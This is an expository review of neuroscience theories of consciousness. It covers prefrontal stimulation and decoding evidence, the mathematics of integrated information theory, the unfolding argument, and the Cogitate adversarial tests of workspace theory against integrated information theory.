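Electrical stimulation of the fusiform gyrus distorts how faces look. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex in the same way offers another test. Raccah, Block and Fox (2021), in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?*, consider what should happen if a surgeon does this while a patient is looking at a doctor's face. If prefrontal activity keeps the face available, or represents the patient's awareness of it, the current should change how the face looks or make it disappear, but should not create experiences unrelated to what the patient is seeing.

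The three authors drew on a study of 67 patients and 1,537 electrode sites across the cortex. Patients noticed an effect about 67% of the time when experimenters stimulated areas devoted to a single sense, such as the primary visual cortex, and least often when they stimulated the most anterior parts of the prefrontal cortex. Patients almost never reported an effect when the experimenters only pretended to stimulate, so suggestion does not explain the difference.

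Some prefrontal sites did affect experience. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, or the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, could produce emotions, thoughts, smells, visual hallucinations or, in one study, a strong will to persevere. But these experiences were not clearly related to the patient's surroundings. Raccah and colleagues conclude that these two areas may support the emotional side of experience. They found no sign of the changes in ongoing perception that one would expect from workspace and higher-order theories.

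Defenders of those theories can reply that the current is too crude to reproduce a distributed code. Michel notes that prefrontal cells use a dense code, in which many cells help represent each content, and that the representations could be spread across the whole region. If so, stimulating a patch of neighbouring cells together would probably not reproduce the pattern for any particular content. In the fusiform face area, by contrast, many cells that respond to faces lie close together, so even a crude current can change how faces look.

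This explains why stimulation rarely creates a new percept, but not why it leaves the existing one unchanged. A current that cannot produce the pattern of activity that encodes a percept might still disrupt a pattern that is already there. To explain the lack of disruption, defenders also have to claim that each electrode affects too few cells to disturb a large and redundant network. That may be true, since researchers do not know how far the current spreads, or even whether it mainly excites cells or inhibits them. But if it is true, the results do not support the theories any more than they count against them.

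The experimenters may also have missed some effects because they relied on open questions, such as whether the patient had experienced any change. Michel describes a patient in whom stimulating a fibre pathway to the lateral prefrontal cortex caused neglect of one side of space. The surgeons noticed only because the patient was marking the middle of a line at the time. People with neglect are often unaware of it, so asking them what has changed is a poor way to detect it. However, neglect is a disorder of attention, so it could abolish an experience by removing one of its prerequisites.

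### Reading contents from prefrontal activity

Dehaene predicts that the prefrontal cortex and related areas hold a code for anything a person is conscious of, and that the code is as detailed as the experience. Researchers test this by training a program, called a decoder, to identify what a subject sees from patterns of brain activity.

Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, used prefrontal activity in monkeys to decode the percept during binocular rivalry between gratings moving in opposite directions. The monkeys gave no reports, so the experimenters inferred the percept from their eye movements. A decoder that worked during rivalry also worked when the experimenters showed the two gratings in alternation. So prefrontal activity carries information about the percept even without a report.

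Block's objection that bored monkeys may think about what they see applies here. Panagiotaropoulos and others answer that such thoughts would have to occur at the same point after every switch and differ reliably between the two directions, which seems unlikely in an animal with nothing to do. Michel finds this answer convincing but suggests that the prefrontal cortex may automatically compute how confident the animal should be in each percept, in which case decoding would pick up the confidence signal.

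Another group tried to leave no time for thought by showing monkeys ten pictures a second, each masking the one before. The group could still decode the pictures from the prefrontal cortex. But Block (2024) points out in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* that the group acknowledged the monkeys might not have seen the pictures consciously. Fast presentation reduces the chance that the signals reflect thoughts, but it also weakens the case that they reflect experience.

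Block argues that decoding is a poor test even for the theories it is supposed to support. In computing, a pointer is a stored address that lets a program find information kept elsewhere. If the prefrontal cortex holds pointers to representations in the visual cortex, it could make a face available without containing a description of it. Failing to decode the face from prefrontal activity would then not count against the theory, and succeeding might only reveal what the person is thinking.

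Pointers fit the router reading of the workspace, but they conflict with Dehaene's prediction that the prefrontal code is as detailed as the experience. That prediction has some support from an illusion in which a moving pattern seems to follow a path it does not follow. Liu and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex represented the illusory path while visual areas tracked the real one. Other results count against the prediction. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that in the Cogitate experiments, a large collaborative test of rival theories, researchers could decode a picture's category from the prefrontal cortex but not its identity. *An embarrassment of richnesses* (2024) argues that the prefrontal cortex does not carry the content of visual experience, given the amount and kinds of content involved. The pointer version avoids these problems, but it is harder to test by decoding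 because it does not predict whether decoding will succeed or fail.

The theory also has difficulty explaining how long an experience lasts. Block describes experiments from three laboratories in which people looked attentively at a picture for up to a second and a half, but their frontal and parietal activity lasted only a few hundred milliseconds. Dehaene expects ignition only when new information enters the workspace, which would explain why the activity is brief. But if seeing a picture consists in its being globally available, something has to keep it available for as long as the person sees it. One group suggested that people may see a steady picture only in brief samples, despite what they report. Alternatively, the visual cortex may sustain the experience while the frontal burst signals that something has changed, which would support Lamme's theory.

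The 2026 preprint by Hesse and others adds to the uncertainty because the switching they found during rivalry also occurred in prefrontal neurons. If everything represented in the workspace were conscious, the monkeys should have seen both pictures in rapid alternation. Dehaene could answer that an ignited state lasts at least 100 milliseconds, so phases of about 60 milliseconds are too short to be ignited states. But the phases for the seen picture are just as short, so he would have to explain what joins them into a lasting percept.

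Recordings from inside the human brain do not yet favour the prefrontal cortex. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reviews these recordings and finds them broadly consistent with a correlate in sensory areas beyond the primary ones. Interfering with the prefrontal cortex would be a more direct test. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes a plan to do this in monkeys and mice and check whether contents can still be decoded from the parietal cortex. If they can, parietal representations do not depend on prefrontal activity, though it would remain unclear whether the animal experienced what they represent.

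### The turbocharger

Mckilliam argues that the prefrontal cortex could still be a constituent of experience in people who have one, even if Boly and colleagues are right that people can have experiences without it. He compares it with a turbocharger, an exhaust-driven pump that forces extra air into a car's engine. Many cars run well without a turbocharger, and those that have one use it mainly at high engine speeds, yet he counts it as part of the mechanism that makes the wheels spin. The starter motor is only a cause, since it plays no further part once the engine is running, and the dial that shows engine speed is only an effect, since tampering with it does not change how the car runs.

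Mckilliam gives three reasons for treating the turbocharger differently. It passes the mutual manipulability test, because pressing the accelerator changes what it does and disabling it changes the car's power. It and the engine also affect each other, so it is neither an earlier cause nor a later effect, and unlike the oxygen in the atmosphere, it is inside the car. Finally, a model that includes it better predicts how the car will respond. He suggests that the prefrontal cortex may belong to the mechanism of consciousness for similar reasons, since it and the sensory cortex constantly affect each other.

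A car can run without its turbocharger, but the turbocharger is still part of the mechanism that drives the car. Its role is different if we are trying to explain how fuel burns in the cylinders, because it supplies air that makes the fuel burn more strongly but isn't part of the burning itself. The prefrontal cortex may be a constituent of experience if experience is like the car's motion. But if experience is more like the burning, the prefrontal cortex may only intensify or prolong something that happens elsewhere, which would also explain the raised thresholds in Del Cul's patients.

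Mckilliam uses "constitutive" broadly, to cover any component of a mechanism. He says readers who prefer a narrower sense can take his argument to be only about which variables belong in a model of the mechanism. He also thinks the case is clearest for global states, which he defines partly by the capacities they give a person, such as directing attention, planning and pursuing goals. On that definition, it is unsurprising that the prefrontal cortex is part of the mechanism of ordinary wakefulness, because planning and pursuing goals depend on it, but it does not follow that the prefrontal cortex is part of the mechanism of seeing red.

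Experiments on anaesthesia raise the same question. In 2018 Pal and colleagues woke anaesthetised rats by applying a drug to the prefrontal cortex, but applying it to two parietal areas did not wake them. *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia* reports the reverse experiment, in which silencing the prefrontal cortex, but not the parietal cortex, slowed the rats' recovery. The paper concludes that the prefrontal cortex is a critical node in the circuits that control arousal. Raccah and colleagues can accept this, since arousal may enable the sensory cortex to produce experience without being part of any experience. *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia*, another study of rats, links the capacity for consciousness to activity in the posteromedial cortex, towards the back of the brain. None of the rats in these studies could report whether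 they had experiences before they began to move.

Damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes can cause akinetic mutism, in which patients follow an examiner with their eyes but do not respond to commands. Mckilliam counts this as a disorder of consciousness because the patients have lost so much of their ability to direct their own mental lives. But according to Boly and colleagues, patients who recover typically say they were conscious all along and lacked the motivation to respond. If they remember correctly, their experience of the world continued even though they had lost many of the capacities that normally come with being awake.

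## Integrated information theory and the role of silent neurons

Lamme and Dehaene disagree about which brain processes make up an experience, but both identify experience with something active neurons do. According to integrated information theory (IIT), a silent neuron can also contribute to an experience, provided it could have fired.

Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, published the first version of the theory in 2004. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) and revised some of the mathematics before its journal publication in 2023.

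### From experience to its substrate

Albantakis and colleagues start with properties that they think every conceivable experience must have, and ask what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. Most researchers instead start with the brain and ask which of its processes go with experience. The first property is that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without experiencing the doubt. Albantakis and colleagues add five more properties and match each one to a requirement on the substrate, meaning the set of units that an observer could manipulate.

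| Property | Claim about every experience | Requirement on the substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience | Its units can affect things and be affected |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the one who has it | Its units affect one another |
| Information | It is this particular experience | Its present state picks out a particular earlier state and a particular later one |
| Integration | It is one whole | Dividing it would lose something |
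| Exclusion | It contains this much, no more and no less | It has definite borders |
| Composition | It has parts that stand in relations | Groups of its units have causes and effects that can overlap |

Someone who wakes up in a white bedroom sees the left and right sides of the room together and does not see the wall behind their head.

Albantakis and colleagues call these properties irrefutable, but *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) treats exclusion as a reasonable assumption that is not obvious from introspection. The step from the second column to the third can also be disputed. Albantakis and colleagues describe it as an inference to a good explanation, so someone could accept every claim about experience and still explain the properties differently. A defender of the workspace theory might say that experience is unified because only one content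 can occupy the workspace at a time.

### Two units that copy each other

We can clarify the requirements by applying the theory's formulas to a system of two units, A and B, each either on or off. At every step, each unit takes the state the other just had. Both are on now, so both will be on at the next step.

IIT measures how strongly the present state determines the next one with a quantity called intrinsic information, or ii:

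ii = p(next | now) × log₂ [ p(next | now) / p(next) ]

Here p(next | now) is the probability of the next state given the present one, and p(next) is the average probability of that next state over all the states the system could be in now, counting each equally. The logarithm grows as the present state raises the probability of the next one further above that average, and the first factor reduces the result if the outcome remains uncertain. In the copying pair, p(next | now) is 1. Only one of the four possible present states leads to both units being on, so p(next) is ¼, and ii is log₂ 4, or 2 "ibits" (intrinsic bits). A similar formula for the preceding state also gives 2.

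To find out whether the pair is a single system, we cut a connection by replacing its signal with random noise, and measure the loss:

φ = p(next | now) × log₂ [ p(next | now) / p_cut(next | now) ]

If we cut the connection from B to A, A comes on only half the time, while B still copies A. The probability that both are on falls from 1 to ½, so φ is 1 ibit. If we cut both connections, the probability falls to ¼ and φ is 2 ibits.

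The theory uses the cut with the smallest loss per connection that the cut could affect. The single cut loses 1 ibit from one connection and the double cut loses 2 ibits from two, so they tie. The theory resolves ties by taking the larger loss, so the pair's system integrated information, written φ_s, is 2 ibits. Taking the smaller loss would give 1 ibit. The journal version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* acknowledges that the treatment of ties is among the mathematical choices that remain open.

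If B copied A but B had no effect on A, cutting the connection from B to A would change nothing and φ_s would be zero. The same holds for any system in which signals run only forwards. The four-unit brain used to test inferences from lesions was such a system, so under IIT all three hypotheses about where the experience lay would be false.

In a larger network, many overlapping groups of units may have a φ_s above zero. By the exclusion requirement, only the group with the highest value can be a substrate of consciousness, and IIT calls this group a complex. A and B together are the complex here, since neither unit's present state influences its own next state and so neither qualifies alone.

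### What the experience is identical with

Finding the complex only locates the substrate of an experience. In IIT, describing the experience itself requires examining every group of units within the complex, including single units, to find which earlier and later states each group determines in a way that its parts do not determine separately. Each such link between a cause and an effect is a distinction. Distinctions are related when their causes or effects concern the same units in the same states. The copying pair has two distinctions, one for each unit, because A and B together determine nothing that they do not already determine separately.

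The distinctions and relations together form the cause-effect structure of the complex. The sum of their φ values is Φ ("big phi"), which is the quantity of consciousness according to IIT.

The central claim of integrated information theory is that an experience is identical with the cause-effect structure of a complex in its present state. Albantakis and colleagues explicitly reject reading this as a correspondence between two separate things. Every property of the experience must be explained by some property of the structure, with nothing added. So an experience does not consist in neurons or their firing. The neurons make up the substrate, and their present state helps determine the structure, but the structure also depends on how each neuron would have affected the others in states that never occurred.

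This differs from the identity theories of the 1950s because under IIT, as Mudrik and colleagues report, an experience is not a process, a function or a computation.

The most detailed application of the claim is to the experience of space. Suppose units form a flat grid and each connects to its neighbours. An unbroken patch of units contributes to the cause-effect structure because dividing it would cut a connection. A patch with a gap can be divided at the gap without loss, so it contributes nothing as a whole. Barrett and colleagues explain that the unbroken patches overlap the way the spots a person can pick out in the visual field do. They count this as a notable achievement, since no other major theory explains why vision feels spread out. But the result is a match between two structures, and Fink's group treats such a match as a condition on neural correlates without concluding that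 the structure is the experience.

### A silent unit and a disabled one

Adding a third unit, C, to the path from B back to A shows why silent neurons matter. B still copies A. C is on unless B was on at the previous step, and A is on unless C was. If A and B are on and C is off, the system stays that way indefinitely, because B keeps C off and A stays on as long as C is off.

C never fires, but it carries B's influence to A. If B went off, C would come on at the next step and A would go off at the step after that. φ_s for the three units is again 2 ibits. The cut that does the least damage for its size covers five possible connections, of which only two exist, and breaking those two reduces the probability of the next state to ¼.

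Now suppose an experimenter disables C, fixing it in the off state. A stays on because nothing can turn it off, and B stays on because it copies A. But B can no longer influence A, so cutting A off from B makes no difference, φ_s is zero, and the complex no longer exists. According to IIT, the system has lost whatever minimal experience it had, although no unit's activity has changed.

IIT calls C inactive in the first case and inactivated in the second. The loss is total in this example only because the system is so small. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* compares the two conditions in a network of five units. When all five units work and unit E is on, Φ is 22.26. If E works but is off, Φ is somewhat lower and there are still 23 distinctions, though some have different causes and effects. If E is disabled, the complex shrinks to the other four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ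 of 3.35.

The theory also implies that a complex whose units are all silent could support an experience as long as they are able to fire, whereas a completely disabled complex would support none. Albantakis's group suggests that this could be an experience of empty space, or the "pure presence" that some meditators describe.

### What an inhibition experiment would mean

When researchers inhibit a region and an experience changes, they usually attribute the change to the loss of firing. But inhibition also removes the region's capacity to fire, and if IIT is right, that loss is enough to change the experience. Suppose part of the visual cortex is quiet because the corresponding part of the visual field is blank. According to IIT, the person should see empty space there. If researchers cool the same tissue until it cannot respond, firing may be no lower than before, but that part of visual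 space should disappear from the experience. IIT also predicts that the person might not notice anything missing.

Chalmers set lesion studies aside partly because a lesion alters the brain's architecture. On IIT, that alteration is what changes the experience.

The theory also conflicts with Miller's tower argument, because under IIT no constituent is redundant. Each unit in a complex contributes to the cause-effect structure, so disabling it changes the structure and therefore the experience. If the experience stays the same, the disabled neurons were not part of its substrate. Two groups within one complex also could not each be enough for the same experience, because the structure of the whole differs from the structure either group would have alone.

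IIT also excludes prerequisites from the minimal sufficient set, because a complex in a given state has the same structure whatever caused that state. An experimenter could still abolish an experience by removing a cause that normally puts the complex into that state. The theory therefore rules out Miller's possibilities by definition but does not make it much easier to identify constituents in the laboratory.

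It also makes isolated stimulation less useful, because silencing the other candidate populations would disable part of the substrate and change the experience under study. A negative result would be uninformative, and a positive one would show only that the remaining neurons support an experience similar enough that the person gives the same report.

### The INTREPID experiments

The INTREPID collaboration is testing whether silent neurons contribute to perception. It brings Tononi together with advocates of two theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Cyriel Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism holds that experience arises from such predictions across several senses and levels of detail. Karl Friston's active inference account adds that experience requires the brain to act on the world, or at least to shift attention. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing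 Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) explains that the theorists committed to predictions in advance, and that a second laboratory will repeat each experiment.

*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test of silent neurons. A mouse with its head held still sees two striped patches for 200 milliseconds, one on each side. It licks a left or right spout to indicate which side the midpoint between them is on. To answer correctly, it has to compare the positions of both patches.

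On some trials the experimenters use light to disable neurons in the left V1 during the first 200 milliseconds, before activity related to the mouse's response spreads through V1. The left V1 handles the right side of the visual field. They spare the neurons that respond to the patches and a margin of about a quarter of a millimetre around them.

The theories make different predictions depending on how active the disabled neurons would otherwise have been.

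- IIT: the mouse should lose its sense of where things are on the right side, as in neglect, even if the disabled neurons were completely silent.
- Neurorepresentationalism: the mouse should be impaired only if the neurons had enough background activity to influence other areas.
- Active inference: the mouse's speed or accuracy may change in either direction, but it should not show neglect.

The experimenters therefore need three levels of background activity, and tried to produce them in a pilot study of two mice by changing the screen behind the patches. With a grey screen, activity in V1 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a black screen, V1 was somewhat active, but switching it off had no significant effect on a downstream area. With a pattern of random dots, switching V1 off did have a significant effect there. These recordings suggest the design is feasible, though with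 so few animals, activity indistinguishable from zero does not guarantee that V1 was silent. The collaboration has not published the results of the main experiment.

A positive result would be hard to interpret. If the disabled neurons would not have fired before the mouse licked, disabling them doesn't change the input to any other neuron. The signals to the mouse's muscles should therefore be the same, and it should lick the same spout. IIT gives no reason to expect otherwise, because in its mathematics each unit's next state depends only on the preceding states. In the three-unit example, too, a report driven by A and B would be the same whether C was silent or disabled. If the mice behave differently, the light has probably altered some activity, perhaps by blocking spikes that the neurons would have fired slightly later. Advocates of the other theories could then use that change to explain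 the result.

A negative result would count against the prediction that IIT's advocates registered. They could still say that the mouse's visual space shrank without affecting its behaviour, or that the higher visual areas, which the experimenters leave alone, preserved enough of the grid. But if the first reply were right, no test that relies on behaviour could detect the effect of silent neurons.

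INTREPID's second experiment avoids part of this problem by studying how people perceive space around blind spots, including those caused by a stroke. IIT predicts that altered connections distort perceived space. But altered connections usually alter firing too, so this experiment provides less evidence about silent neurons.

### The posterior hot zone

IIT's advocates expect the main complex in the human brain to lie mostly towards the back of the cortex. They base this on how Φ depends on wiring. In one of their simulations, a ring of six units that copy one another has a Φ of only 7.65, because it has few distinctions and relations. Six units with different functions and many cross-connections reach 11,452. A network of weakly linked modules divides into several small complexes.

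The cerebellum, at the back of the brain below the cortex, has several times more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute nothing to experience. This fits the theory because the cerebellum is highly modular. Much of the posterior cortex, by contrast, resembles a dense lattice of specialised units. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* presents this as a reason to look for the complex there. Nobody has calculated and compared φ_s for the posterior and frontal cortex.

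The best-known direct evidence comes from sleep. In *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017), Francesca Siclari, Tononi and others recorded electrical activity from people's scalps with a dense net of electrodes, woke them repeatedly during the night and asked what they had been experiencing just before. A posterior region, which the researchers called a "hot zone", showed less low-frequency activity before people reported a dream than before they reported no experience. This held in both rapid-eye-movement sleep, traditionally associated with dreaming, and other sleep.

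Faster activity in parts of the zone also accompanied particular dream contents. For example, dreams that included faces were accompanied by faster activity near the fusiform face area. In a further test, the researchers monitored the zone during non-rapid-eye-movement sleep and predicted with about 87% accuracy whether the person would report a dream.

The study is valuable because it compares experience with no experience during sleep, without a stimulus or a task. The person still has to remember the dream after waking, so the difference might reflect memory. But some people said they had been dreaming and could not recall what about, and the posterior difference also appeared between these awakenings and those that followed no experience.

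Other researchers have not found the same signal. In *The Dream Catcher experiment* (2020), Wong and colleagues gave a separate, blinded team 54 one-minute recordings of non-rapid-eye-movement sleep, half of which preceded reports of dreaming. The team could not sort them better than chance using the strength of the brain's rhythms. The study was small and used a different method of classification, so it does not refute the earlier finding, but it suggests that the signal is less robust than the 87% figure implies.

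Even if the hot zone is a reliable correlate, the dream results do not favour IIT over Lamme's theory, which also locates visual experience towards the back of the brain. Tononi's group links slow rhythms to periods when neurons cannot influence one another effectively, although their connections remain. On this reading, dreaming begins when the posterior neurons regain their causal power. But they also resume more normal firing, so anyone who identifies experience with neural activity can explain the dreams equally well. Scientific American reported that the Cogitate experiments, which tested waking people, did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that IIT's advocates had predicted.

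### The unfolding argument

Systems that behave identically can have very different values of Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* illustrates this with three devices that could each control a tollbooth, opening the gate after the eighth valid coin. Each has three internal units and goes through an equivalent cycle of eight states, but the units are wired differently in each device. One has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and another 3.64. In the third, the first unit affects the other two but they don't affect it, so φ_s is zero and the device as a whole is not a complex.

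In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog turned this feature of the theory into an objection:

1. Researchers learn about experience through reports and other behaviour.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. So no experiment that relies on those outputs can show that one is conscious and the other is not.
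4. IIT implies that the network with feedback may be conscious and the other cannot be.
5. Therefore IIT is either false or untestable.

Unfolding a network replaces each loop with a series of copies of the units in it. If a unit influences itself through a loop over ten time steps, the new network contains ten copies of the unit, one for each step, and signals move only forwards. The unfolded network may need vastly more units than the original, but the argument requires only that unfolding is possible in principle.

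Recordings from inside the two networks would reveal the difference in wiring. Doerig and colleagues reply that we cannot treat any internal feature as a sign of consciousness until we have shown that it goes with experience. Showing this depends on reports, and both networks would give the same reports.

IIT's advocates hold that consciousness is "about being, not doing", and that an ordinary digital computer could behave like a conscious being without being conscious. They therefore reject the assumption that two systems with the same behaviour must be equally conscious. In a 2020 reply, Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun objected that the unfolding argument depends on this assumption, which they regard as a kind of functionalism or behaviourism. In their view, researchers can start with human beings, whose experience is not in doubt, find the physical structure that best explains it, and then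 apply the result to other systems.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the theory can never have any evidence, since scientists often extend a theory from cases they can check to cases they cannot. But the extension is only as good as the evidence from human beings, where the same difficulty arises on a smaller scale. To show that experience depends on causal structure and not on the functions it carries out, researchers would need to vary one without the other. If they keep every function the same, the person's reports will also stay the same, so the reports cannot show whether the experience has changed.

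Interventions may help a little, because an unfolded network that matches a brain's normal behaviour need not respond to damage in the same way. Experimenters could therefore tell the two apart by disabling parts of each. This would confirm the known difference in their organisation, but it would not show whether both had been conscious before the damage.

Doerig and colleagues also aimed the unfolding argument at recurrent processing theory. Lamme can avoid the objection in a way that IIT cannot if he treats feedback as just the way most brains organise a visual scene, since an unfolded network that organised the scene would then be conscious. If he holds that consciousness requires feedback itself, he faces the same objection as IIT.

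### Testing an identity claim

IIT has led to some of the most useful experiments in the field. Starting in the 2000s, Marcello Massimini and others applied a magnetic pulse to the cortex and recorded the electrical response across the scalp. In conscious people, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in some patients with brain injuries, it stays local or looks much the same everywhere. Doctors can use a measure of the response's complexity to help assess unresponsive patients.

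Barrett and colleagues regard these results as encouraging but point out that they do not test the theory's distinctive claims. They distinguish weak IIT, which links consciousness in particular experiments with integration and information, from strong IIT, which identifies every experience with a cause-effect structure. The results support weak IIT but arguably fit the workspace theory just as well. Researchers have never computed Φ for a real physical system, and Barrett and colleagues argue that it is not well defined for one. The measures used so far are proxies that do not approximate Φ.

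This gap was central to a public dispute. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated the early Cogitate results as support for the theory when, in their view, the experiments had not tested its core claims. Longer articles from both sides appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Criticism has since extended to other theories. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) describes a paper by Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, which concludes that grand theories, including IIT, have not proved their worth.

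IIT's advocates make risky predictions and help their rivals test them, so "pseudoscience" is a poor description of the theory. They accept, for instance, that it would count against IIT if the substrate of consciousness lacked the anatomy that a maximum of integrated information requires. But the critics are right that confirming a prediction about the location of that substrate would not confirm that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure. Chemists could test whether water is H2O because they could measure its composition separately from its appearance. A comparable test of IIT would require working out the cause-effect structure of a piece of cortex and using it to predict something new about a person's experience. Tononi's group concedes that the full calculation is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units.

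## Experiments designed to decide between the theories

Experimenters can test integrated information theory (IIT) and global neuronal workspace theory by checking their advocates' predictions about which brain areas should be active during an experience, and for how long. They rely on these predictions because nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, and no scan shows directly whether a content is globally available. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) notes that support for a theory often depends heavily on the researchers' choice of methods. This suggests that researchers tend to confirm what they already believe.

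Adversarial collaboration is a way to reduce this bias. Supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment, what each theory predicts, and which results would count against each theory. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice in the early 2000s.

The Cogitate consortium used an adversarial collaboration to test integrated information theory (IIT) against global neuronal workspace theory. Stanislas Dehaene represented workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented IIT. They helped draw up the predictions, but researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, four months before the consortium presented the final results of its first experiment.

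### The pictures and the predictions

The study enrolled 256 people and used three recording methods because each has different weaknesses. A scanner measured blood flow and oxygen in 120 people, which locates activity well but tracks changes slowly. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and is fast but less precise about location. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which are precise about both timing and location but cover only parts of the brain. For the scanner and MEG, the researchers used a third of the data to settle their analysis methods and the rest to test the predictions.

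Participants looked at clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and false fonts, which are letter-like shapes from no real alphabet. Each category had 20 items, shown from the front, left or right for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks, participants looked for one specific face and one specific object, so the letters and false fonts were irrelevant to the task. In other blocks, the faces and objects were irrelevant. The direction and duration of the pictures never mattered to the task. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people consciously saw the irrelevant pictures too.

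The two camps registered predictions on three questions.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can a decoder find what the person sees? | Best in the posterior cortex, with no gain from adding prefrontal signals | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the experience, in the posterior cortex | A prefrontal burst about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears and another after it disappears |
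| Which areas synchronise? | Face and object areas with V1 and V2, throughout the experience | Face and object areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

IIT's advocates did not treat the decoding prediction as critical. Their theory concerns the effects neurons have on one another and implies little about how much an outside observer can decode from their activity.

### What a decoder could read

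To test whether decoding depended on the task, the researchers trained decoders on task-irrelevant pictures and tested them on task-relevant ones, and vice versa. They also tried to decode which way a face was turned, which was never relevant to the task.

| | Face or object, posterior | Face or object, prefrontal | Direction of face, posterior | Direction of face, prefrontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
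| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Electrodes | Over 95% | 70% | 95% | Not above chance |
| MEG | Above chance | Above chance | 75% | 35% |
| Scanner | 75% | 60% | 45% | Not above chance |

The prefrontal cortex therefore carried information about category even when the category did not matter, as workspace theory predicts. But it carried little or no information about direction. The electrode data were five to nine times more probable if prefrontal activity carried no such information than if it did, and the slight effect in MEG may have leaked from posterior areas. A separate analysis found no information in the prefrontal cortex about which particular face or object the person was looking at.

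Adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones did not improve decoding and sometimes made it worse. Both theories allow for this result, because according to workspace theory the prefrontal cortex broadcasts content without adding to it.

The participants presumably saw which way a face was turned. If seeing this consists in having the information globally available, the information must be available somewhere. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only abstract features such as category, which would give it a smaller role than Dehaene proposed. Alternatively, the prefrontal cortex may hold only a pointer to the details in the visual cortex.

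### How long the activity lasted

IIT passed the test of duration, though on rather thin evidence. Of 657 posterior electrodes, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. Twelve of these, mostly in early visual areas, responded to every category, and the other thirteen favoured particular categories, mostly faces. Only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes showed the sustained response. Most of the others responded only at the moment a face appeared.

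The overall pattern of posterior activity distinguished faces from objects for the full 1.5 seconds. It also carried lasting information about which object a person was looking at, but not about which face. Information about a face's direction faded after half a second, even though the face stayed on the screen, facing the same way. The MEG data matched neither theory's pattern.

Workspace theory's prediction failed more clearly. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded to the pictures, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found paired bursts at 10 electrodes in the visual cortex, so it could detect them. A less restrictive search found one prefrontal electrode with paired bursts, but they came only 0.15 seconds after the picture appeared and after it disappeared.

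### Which areas synchronised

The registered measure of synchrony was whether rhythms in two areas kept a steady timing relative to each other. Face and object areas did synchronise with V1 and V2, but the synchrony ended within about 0.75 seconds and occurred only in slow rhythms, below 25 cycles per second. IIT had predicted lasting synchrony in faster rhythms. Most of the observed synchrony arose because both areas responded to the same picture. Workspace theory did no better on this measure, since the electrodes showed no synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the predicted period.

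The researchers then looked for activity that rises and falls together in two areas, a measure they had not registered as the critical test. On this measure, face and object areas were connected with the prefrontal cortex at about the time workspace theory predicts, and object areas were connected with V1 and V2 only briefly. This gives workspace theory some support, but less than a registered test would have given. The comparison was also uneven, because 472 electrodes lay in the prefrontal cortex and only 12 in V1 and V2.

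### How each side answered

When the consortium presented the final results of the experiment in New York in June 2023, Koch conceded a bet with David Chalmers, who in 1998 had wagered a crate of wine that scientists would not locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years (Nautilus, *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*, 2025). Rony Hirschhorn, a member of the consortium, said in an interview that both theories "have some homework to do" (Middlebrooks, *Oscar Ferrante, Rony Hirschhorn and Alex Lepauvre discuss putting integrated information*, 2025).

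Workspace theorists' main reply is about the missing burst when a picture disappears. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a 2026 plan whose authors include advocates of both theories, says that workspace theory does not directly predict such a burst, which should occur only if the person is aware that the picture has gone. The prediction in the Cogitate paper has no such condition. Nobody asked participants whether they noticed each disappearance, so the reply could be right, but people looking straight at a face would normally notice when it vanished. Ferrante and colleagues regard the change to a blank screen as a clear change in experience that the theory has yet to explain.

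The 2026 protocol also changes workspace theory's account of the time between the two bursts. In the version tested in Cogitate, a silent, non-conscious store held the content during that time, even though the person went on seeing the picture. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that seeing consists in global availability. In the new version, the workspace actively maintains the content for as long as the person is conscious of it. This removes the conflict but fits the Cogitate recordings less well, because the electrodes revealed a picture's category in the prefrontal cortex for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

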